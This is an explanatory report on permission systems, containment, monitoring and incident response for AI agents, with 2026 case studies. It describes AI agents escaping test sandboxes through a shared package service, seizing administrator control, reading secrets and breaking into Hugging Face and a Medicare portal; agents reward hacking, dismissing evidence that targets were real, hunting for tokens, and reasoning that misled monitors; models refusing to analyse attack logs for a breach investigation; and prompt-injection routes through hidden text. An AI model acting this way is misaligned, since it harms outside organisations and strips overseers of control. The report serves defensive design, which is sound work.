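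The paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The NCCoE project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and invites more. A company that needs a permission system before NIST publishes its practice guide has to assemble one from existing standards.

### The confused deputy

A program with legitimate rights can be led to use them for someone who lacks them, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company lets an agent write anywhere on its computers so that the agent can install updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

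Two changes would prevent this. The company could remove the agent's write access to logs, which the agent doesn't need for updates. The system could also check whether the person making the request is allowed to delete logs. If the system used tokens, the employee would have to supply one for the logs, and the agent could not use its own instead.

Checking the user's permissions does not help when the harmful instruction comes from a document the agent reads. Suppose a manager is allowed to send contracts to outside lawyers, and a web page contains hidden text telling the manager's agent to send them to a stranger. The agent is working for the manager, the manager is allowed to read the contracts, and both are allowed to send email, so each permission looks correct. To catch the problem, the system would need a record that the stranger's address came from the web page, which ordinary permission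 systems do not keep.

### An agent that launches training jobs

A research agent might read the results of one training job and start the next. The jobs use the weights, but the agent itself never needs access to the weights. It therefore sends a scheduler a form that names an approved training program, a dataset and a few settings. The scheduler checks the form and starts the job under a separate identity, the job runner, which can load the weights inside the weight enclave.

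| Request by the agent | Decision | Conditions or reason | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a job that uses the weights | Allow | Approved program and dataset; at most 64 chips | 8 hours |
| Stop a job | Allow | Only a job that this agent started | 8 hours |
| Read test scores | Allow | Numbers only, at most one kilobyte a minute | 8 hours |
| Read, copy or export weights | Refuse | Only the job runner loads them | None |
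| Change the training program | Refuse | The agent may propose a change for two people to review | None |
| Change its own network rules | Refuse | It could remove its outbound limits | None |
| Create credentials or grant permissions | Refuse | It could give itself everything above | None |
| Edit or delete logs | Refuse | Investigators need them | None |

The job runner could become a confused deputy too. If the agent could supply its own training program, it could write one that copies the weights into a file the agent can read. The agent would obtain the weights without asking to read them. Letting the agent choose where the job saves its output could have the same effect, so the scheduler should set that location itself.

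The condition on stopping jobs addresses a mistake agents have already made. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case where a user asked an agent to cancel a job. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

The six agencies would probably object to this agent altogether, since they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. AI companies have already gone further. Anthropic says Claude routinely has access that could take down one of the company's internal services. A company that accepts this risk has even more reason to write out what each agent may not do.

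### How one grant breaks both directions

Suppose the agent's jobs keep failing because it lacks a key for a new data store, so an engineer lets it create credentials. The agent could misuse this permission without being hostile. The next time it gets an access error, it may create a key for the job runner's identity, because that identity has access to everything the job needs.

The agent can now read the weights directly, which breaks inbound containment. If the key works from other machines, the agent can use it from a machine that its network rules do not cover, which breaks outbound containment. Anyone who takes over the agent or copies the key can do the same. Revoking the agent's original token would not disable the new key.

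Anthropic has seen agents make similar choices. One agent got an access error and began searching settings files for other tokens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another case, in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. An automated reviewer caught the mismatch.

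The permission system can prevent this failure by not letting any actor grant a right it doesn't hold. The agent can't read the weights, so it couldn't create a key that gives access to them. Progent, a policy language for agents' tool calls, applies a related rule. According to *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that help maintain industrial equipment, Progent stops an attack from silently expanding what an agent may do. The six agencies also recommend barring agents from changing their own privileges.

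### Taking permissions back

A permission with an expiry time ends even if everyone forgets about it, but an administrator sometimes has to revoke one early. How quickly this takes effect depends on how services check tokens. If a service accepts any correctly signed token until it expires, a 15-minute token may keep working for up to 15 minutes after the administrator revokes it. If the service checks every request with a central system, revocation takes effect at once, but an outage of that system stops everyone's work. A company can use central checks for the weights and short-lived tokens for routine files.

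Revocation is harder when agents pass work to other agents. If one agent gives a second agent a token and the second gives a third a narrower one, the system should record the whole chain so that revoking the first token also cancels the others. Similarly, when an employee leaves, the company has to find every agent acting on their behalf and either stop it or assign it to someone else.

Revoking a permission may not stop work that has already begun. An agent that loses the right to start training jobs may leave several running for days. The company should decide beforehand whether to cancel those jobs.

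### Human approval

Operators ask a person to approve actions that are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid. This works poorly when requests are frequent. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless, but an experiment provides more direct evidence.

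Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than people at work because their own files were not at risk, but the decline over a session suggests that repetition reduces attention.

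Asking people for permission less often therefore improves security as well as convenience. When Anthropic put Claude Code's commands in a sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84%. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections may reflect disagreements about the work rather than safety, but the gap suggests that people review larger decisions more carefully. For the research agent, a person could approve a week's experiments and their total computing budget once, and the scheduler could enforce that budget for each job.

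The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They should consider each action's possible impact, its likelihood and how easily someone could reverse it. Users can undermine such rules by creating permanent exceptions. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing any command.

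### An automated reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a second model that reviews the agent's actions. The reviewer first decides quickly whether to allow an action. If it would block the action, it reviews the same information again, this time reasoning before it makes a final decision. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" ones, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The final system blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and allowed 17% of the overeager ones.

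Applied to 1,000 commands, of which 10 are overeager, these rates give the following results:

| | Harmless commands blocked, out of 990 | Overeager commands let through, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 84 | 0.7 |
| Both checks | 4 | 1.7 |

The second check prevents about 80 mistaken blocks but lets one more overeager command through. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the expected number of misses could be from one to three.

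The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. This keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision and keeps instructions hidden in documents from reaching the reviewer. As a result, however, the reviewer can't always tell where the agent got a name or an address. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

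In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It caught 800 that the testers approved, while the testers caught only six that it missed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 of the 1,053 commands. This is a small gain for interrupting every user, at least when reviewers are as inattentive as these testers. An expert who checks a few important changes could add much more, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

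Commands designed to fool the reviewer can get past it more often than accidental mistakes do. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used the results to improve auto mode, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. An automated reviewer should therefore judge only actions that the permission table leaves open. The system should refuse every attempt by the research agent to export the weights, even if the request looks reasonable to the reviewer.

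### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

Permission checks and reviewers judge an action after the agent has chosen it. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, limits what can influence the choice. It builds on a proposal by Simon Willison to divide an agent between two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. CaMeL works as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside documents. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call.
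2. An interpreter, a separate piece of software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program has to make sense of untrusted text, it sends the text to a reading model that has no tools. The answer goes into a variable that the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, calls these labels capabilities.
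5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague. The program contains one call to send an email, addressed to that colleague. If the notes contain hidden instructions to write to a stranger too, they may spoil the summary, but they can't add a second email. If the program has to look up the colleague's address in the notes, an attacker could substitute another address. The labels would then show that the new recipient isn't allowed to read the notes, and the policy could refuse the call. In the case of the manager's contracts, this information about who may read the data was missing.

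According to *ConfGuard*, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate of five models by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and that of the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, by an average of 13.4 points. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for results it has not seen, so the tool descriptions must specify the exact format of those results.

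Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way around the protection. They built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database contained hidden instructions to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated this text as untrusted, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the third. The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user, so its planning model read the hidden instructions and added the email to its plan.

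Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On the benchmark of professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

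Whether this protection is worth losing 13 points of task success depends on how much one trusts the model. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the same test, and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. But the test used fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt to a model have succeeded against every leading model in large tests. A fixed plan keeps hidden text from adding new actions, however persuasive that text is. The drop in task success would not be worthwhile for an agent that sorts newsletters, but it is easier to justify for one that can start jobs on valuable weights.

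### Newer versions of the idea

A fixed plan suits a task whose steps the model can predict. It suits web browsing less well, because what a click does depends on the current page and many buttons appear only after earlier clicks. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tries to extend the approach to browsers. Agents that remember earlier work also need protection across requests, because hidden instructions that reach an agent's memory could affect it each time it starts. *SPA* (2026) aims to provide this protection.

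Plans also fail midway. If a tool reports an error, the agent needs to know what went wrong, but the report could contain an attacker's instructions. *Kaer* (2026) isolates such feedback while the system repairs its plan, and accepts the new plan only if it satisfies the original policies or the user authorises an exception. Reducing untrusted feedback to a few possible values can also make it safer. The research agent's plan, for instance, could let the reading model choose one of three learning rates after reading the last job's results. Hidden text in those results could cause a bad choice and waste some computing time, but it couldn't make the agent start a different kind of job.

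Another approach lets the agent write new code but checks the code before running it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of unforgeable tokens to a programming language. The agent writes in a restricted form of Scala, in which it can open a file or a connection only through a capability that the operator has provided. The compiler, which checks the code and translates it into a runnable program, rejects code that uses any other capability or keeps one after its permitted use ends. Code that handles secret data can only calculate with it, not write it to a file or send it elsewhere. Odersky and colleagues found no significant loss in task performance. Hidden text can still influence what the agent writes, but that code must pass the same check. The protection depends on the compiler and the library of approved functions having no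 exploitable mistakes.

Designs that enforce permissions outside the model should still work when an attacker controls the model completely. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests this by inserting the malicious tool call directly instead of tricking the model into making it, so the result depends mainly on the permission system rather than on how well the model resists persuasion.

CaMeL also trusts the user's request, which can be a mistake. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a planning model would have treated the upload of the cloud credentials as part of the task and included it in the program. CaMeL could have blocked the upload only if someone had written a policy that kept those credentials from leaving the company.

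## Noticing a breach and stopping the model

Any limit on an agent can fail, so its operator needs a way to notice a breach and a plan, written in advance, for ending it. Without one, an agent can do a lot of damage while people work out who is in charge. In the most serious case of 2026, OpenAI had three warnings in about six weeks before its agents broke into another company's servers.

### The steps of a response

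1. Detect the problem. A monitor, an employee or an outsider notices something the agent should be unable to do, such as reaching the public internet from a sealed sandbox.
2. Decide whether to act. The person on duty checks whether the alert is false, and treats it as real if they can't tell quickly.
3. Cut network access. Responders block traffic at a point the agent doesn't control, such as a firewall outside its host machine.
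4. Revoke credentials. This covers every key the agent held or could have read, and every account it created. If the agent could have read a key that signs new tokens, responders have to replace that key too.
5. Stop the runs. Responders pause the agent, then any other run that uses the same model or the same environment.
6. Secure the weights. They restrict who can load the model, so that nobody restarts it by accident, and check whether the agent reached any weights.
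7. Preserve evidence. They copy disks, memory, logs and transcripts.
8. Notify those affected. These include the owners of systems the agent entered, the makers of any flawed software and, where the law requires it, the authorities.
9. Rebuild. Engineers replace damaged systems with clean ones and close the route the agent used.

Cutting the network, revoking credentials and stopping the runs should take minutes, and different people can do them at the same time. Preserving evidence is a later step, but the earlier steps can destroy evidence. Deleting a virtual machine destroys the contents of its memory, while pausing it keeps them, so responders should pause first and delete later.

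The most useful alerts are for events that should never happen. Nothing in a sealed test environment should connect to a public address, so a single such connection justifies stopping the run. Operators can also plant decoy credentials that no legitimate program uses. Alerts about heavy traffic or odd use of a real credential need more interpretation, which takes time and makes a wrong decision more likely.

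### Who can stop a run

The person on duty should be able to stop any run at any hour without anyone else's approval. The team that started the run wants its results and may hesitate to stop it, and a senior manager may be asleep. Restarting should need approval from more people, including someone from outside the team, because a mistaken restart can cause another breach, while a mistaken stop mostly wastes computing time.

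If a pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and would prevent the entire $5 million loss from a real breach, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 20,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or 0.4%. These figures are illustrative, but a breach usually costs far more than a pause, so the person on duty shouldn't wait until a breach seems likely.

Frequent false alarms make this policy expensive. Fifty a week would cost $1 million in the same example, and staff would probably start dismissing them, much as Claude Code users came to approve almost every permission prompt. An operator can lower the cost of each pause by making runs easy to resume from a recent checkpoint, and can fix or remove monitors whose alarms are usually false.

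### The boundary around OpenAI's tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, so safety depended heavily on the sandbox. Most of the activity that followed came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

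The agents' code ran in containers with no direct internet access. Many tasks need software packages, so the containers could contact Artifactory, a commercial package service that OpenAI hosted internally. The service had its own internet access to fetch packages from public sources. Agents were supposed to be able to use it only to request packages.

According to OpenAI, many workloads accessed this service with the same credential. A flaw in the service therefore weakened every sandbox connected to it, however well each container isolated its own code. The agents reached the public internet through the service and from there broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

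### Warnings before the break-in

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent misuse the package service, and saw cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
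| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, kept its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was ready | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | None; OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an AI agent of unknown origin | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
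| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI connected the two incidents and told Hugging Face |

The decision on 27 June was probably the most harmful. Agents had gained administrator control of the package service only the day before, and they kept it until 5 July. The responders had already found the run responsible for the scan, so they could easily have stopped it, which might have cut the agents' access from nine days to one. Stopping it would also have given the responders a reason to look at the package service before it failed.

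The response on 5 July was much better. Staff preserved evidence, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known flaw in the service and told the software's maker the next day. But they left the service's route to the internet in place. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents used a different flaw to reach the internet again. An operator that finds a compromised service should assume it contains more flaws and ask whether the agents need it at all.

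OpenAI says its staff did not yet understand what the activity meant for containment. The May warning came from people watching how a model behaved, while the people handling the July outage were dealing with a security fault. A log shared by both groups, recording anything agents do outside their permitted limits, would have made the connection easier to see.

### From the alert to the link with Hugging Face

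The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Agents in another run also regained control of the package service, using key material left over from the earlier activity. Replacing that key and clearing the old files would have closed this route, but OpenAI had not done both.

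On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company, cut off outbound traffic and took the package service out of the research environment. They began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage.

Preserved files revealed the link to Hugging Face. When OpenAI reported the credentials it had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Both companies had also found traces of the same account on an outside storage service. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's public notice.

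OpenAI then locked down the weights, using an inbound measure to end an outbound failure. If it had only stopped the current runs, a researcher could still have started the same model in another environment. By 23 July the company had shut down all known work with that family of models and restricted access to their weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

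On 29 July, six days after the main lockdown, OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. A complete inventory of the weights would let a company find such copies much faster.

### The damage and Hugging Face's own response

The incident involved far more agents than a person could watch individually. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside investigators identified about 1,200 agents in the wider activity, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained working credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines.

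In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also used credentials exposed on the internet to enter four accounts on four services run by other companies. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or on the products they use.

Hugging Face contained the attack before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected systems and replaced credentials, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. It also told users to change their access tokens, called in outside investigators and notified law enforcement.

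Tom's Hardware reports that, during the investigation, Hugging Face first asked two of Anthropic's models to analyse the attack logs, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. A company that plans to use AI to investigate a breach should check beforehand that its chosen model will analyse such logs.

### New isolation and shutdown rules

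OpenAI's repairs reduce its dependence on any one barrier. OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by models to run in virtual machines. Two layers of network controls surround that code, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. If agents get through the first layer, the second should still block their traffic. This works only if no account or shared service can change both layers, so OpenAI is also adding controls that prevent workloads from altering their own network limits. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

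The company has also extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning (chain of thought). Before the break-in, this monitoring covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not the evaluations involved. The company now requires it for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

The new shutdown rules work as follows:

- The monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity.
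- The most severe alerts page security staff and researchers at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment.
- If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.
- A revised response plan will specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

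A pause within 30 minutes of the alert on 19 July would have come about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. However, that alert came from an ordinary security tool, and OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning. The rule should apply to alerts from both. Even then, up to an hour could pass between the first concerning action and the pause, which may be too long for agents that can take over a cluster in an afternoon. OpenAI's long-term aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

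OpenAI argues that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. An earlier page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June responders received an alert, found the right run and let it continue.

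The repairs led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the release of its Astra model.

### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

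OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour mainly to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its developers did not intend. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may have had no solution. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI had let them use far more computation than its customers can buy. As they kept trying, some turned to increasingly risky methods. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's production software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during these tests.

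The company admits that its organisation contributed. It says some early signals should have led to a faster response, and that it is still reviewing the practices behind its decisions in May, June and July.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the models' behaviour. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had first said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers, but the investigators concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

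In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for inviting outside investigators but call the investigation inadequate. The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for much of the analysis. They had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents, and they received much of the data late. OpenAI also limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. Jackson and Ford mainly object that OpenAI, which had a strong interest in the outcome, chose both the investigators and what they could see.

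The dates exclude the late-May warning and the hours after the alert on 19 July. The investigators' statement, reprinted in beSpacific (2026), also excludes OpenAI's investigation process from their scope. The outside review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in early July, but the public still depends on OpenAI for most of what it knows about how the company responded. Forlini also points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge whether clearer limits in the instructions would have helped.

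Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. He asked the company to release details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. OpenAI's August publications cover much of this, but an outside investigator would need to see the underlying records to confirm it.

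### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding signs of internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the breach.

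The models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environments, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the environments, had left them connected. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation. In the incident that Anthropic initially considered most serious, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published harmful code that 15 real systems ran.

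In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A company that discovers one breach should therefore search well beyond the runs it first suspects and tell the public that its count may change.

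Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. Its later assessment found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. One research model did stop when it concluded that it had entered a real system. But when Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so an operator can't count on a model to stop itself even if it has done so once.

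These cases also show that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the old transcripts, one type missed the incident with the harmful code because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. A rule that ends a sealed test at its first connection to a public address would apply regardless of the model's reasoning.

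Anthropic has since added an automatic monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action and ends the task without waiting for a person to decide, and it alerts a person. Anthropic also paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models until it had new rules for the organisations that run the tests. Those organisations must now agree to verify each environment's network settings before a test, monitor the model during the test and end any run that leaves its permitted scope.

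Anthropic's new rules also cover cases where a model is deliberately given internet access. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, given access for one of the institute's tests, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic now works with outside testers to decide whether the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. METR is investigating Anthropic's four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement that lets it see transcripts from outside the incident period and speak to employees about confidential matters. METR had much less time and access at OpenAI.

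### The Medicare breach and late notification

Even after a developer contains a breach, those affected may be unable to protect themselves until they are notified. Notification times varied greatly across the main cases of 2026.

| Incident | Break-in | When the developer recognised it | When it sent notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
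| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI gave an internal agent a research task about medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards of a public model. It got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and messages. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

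OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident. It had documented the case by 12 August, up to 54 days after the break-in, but waited at least another 29 days before telling the Australian government. OpenAI now says it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of press reports and company statements. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

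Waiting for a complete account left the portal's flaw open to anyone else who found it, and only the Australian government could fix it. An early notice may contain mistakes, but Hugging Face handled that uncertainty by publishing early and correcting itself later. In its first notice, the company said that it was still assessing the effect on customers. It added a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and corrected part of it three days later, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

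The notice also moved slowly after it arrived. OpenAI emailed it to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, used for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate that day. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had offered a briefing, but according to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September.

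A first notice needs to state only which system was affected, when it was accessed, what the agent appears to have done and how to reach the investigators. The developer should send it to a named security contact at the affected organisation and ask for confirmation. If nobody replies within a day, the developer should call the organisation and contact the country's cybersecurity agency.

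## Testing whether containment holds

Few of the breaches of 2026 were discovered by tests designed to find them. Hugging Face noticed one, an outside tip revealed another, and Anthropic found its own cases by searching old records. To find weaknesses sooner, an organisation has to decide what would count as a containment failure and then try to cause one.

### A claim that a test can disprove

To be testable, a containment claim must specify an attacker, a boundary and a period. "The weights are secure" is too vague, because no particular result would prove it false. A company might instead claim that a criminal group with one contractor's account can't copy the weights out of the research cluster within 90 days. For an agent, the company might claim that a particular model, given a command line and eight hours, can't connect to any address outside its allowlist.

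The claim also shows how far a test result applies. A test that starts from a contractor's account gives little evidence of what someone could do from an administrator's account, and a test in March doesn't cover a server installed in April. Outbound containment needs to be tested again for each new model, because the model is the attacker.

The company should make a separate claim about detection, for example that a forbidden connection will alert the person on duty within five minutes. Before testing, it should also write down which result would make it stop using the system, because people who want to continue after a failed test can usually find a reason not to count it.

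### Checking the settings

A configuration check compares a system's real settings with the intended ones. It needs few enough resources to run automatically before every job. A program can list the accounts that can read each copy of the weights, look for a route from the sandbox to the internet, and confirm that logs reach their protected store. Such a check would probably have caught the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's outside test environments connected to the internet.

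Tests should check a setting's actual effect as well as its configured value. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from its data-labelling contractors without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so reviewers had no flags to see. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. It could have found the gap on the first day if it had sent a daily test message through each platform, using harmless text that the classifiers should always block.

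Correct settings don't rule out a flaw in the software that enforces them. Before the July break-out, OpenAI's containers had no direct internet access, as the company intended.

### Trying what should fail

Another kind of test runs inside the sandbox and attempts things the policy forbids, such as connecting to a public address or opening a file on the host. Each attempt should fail and leave a log entry. The test should also try one permitted connection and confirm that it succeeds, because a broken network could otherwise be mistaken for working containment. For the weights, a tester can request a file from an ordinary employee's account, then from an authorised account without the second approval.

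These tests are good at catching mistakes that an update introduces, so they should run after every change. But they cover only the routes somebody thought of. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) makes a similar objection to Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Answers to those eight are weak evidence about a ninth, because Anthropic prepared them with the eight in mind.

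A company can reduce this problem by having a separate team write some of the tests and keep those tests secret from the engineers who build the limits. If the limits block all 50 routes the engineers knew about but only 16 of 20 they hadn't seen, the second result is a better guide to what an attacker would find.

### Staging a theft

In a staged theft, the company hires a team to act as thieves, gives them a starting position, such as a new employee's laptop, and tells them what to steal. The target should be a decoy file of random numbers, as large as the weights and behind the same protections, so that nobody has to move the real ones. Few of the defenders should know about the exercise, since those who know would pay more attention than usual. The company then measures how far the team got and when anyone noticed. If the team finishes on the third day and the alarm comes on the fifth,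 the defence has failed, even though the monitoring detected the theft.

One successful attack is enough to disprove the claim that containment holds. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme. The break-in shows that a few people with a rival's model could get past some of the outer barriers, but not that a thief could reach the weights, which should have further barriers around them.

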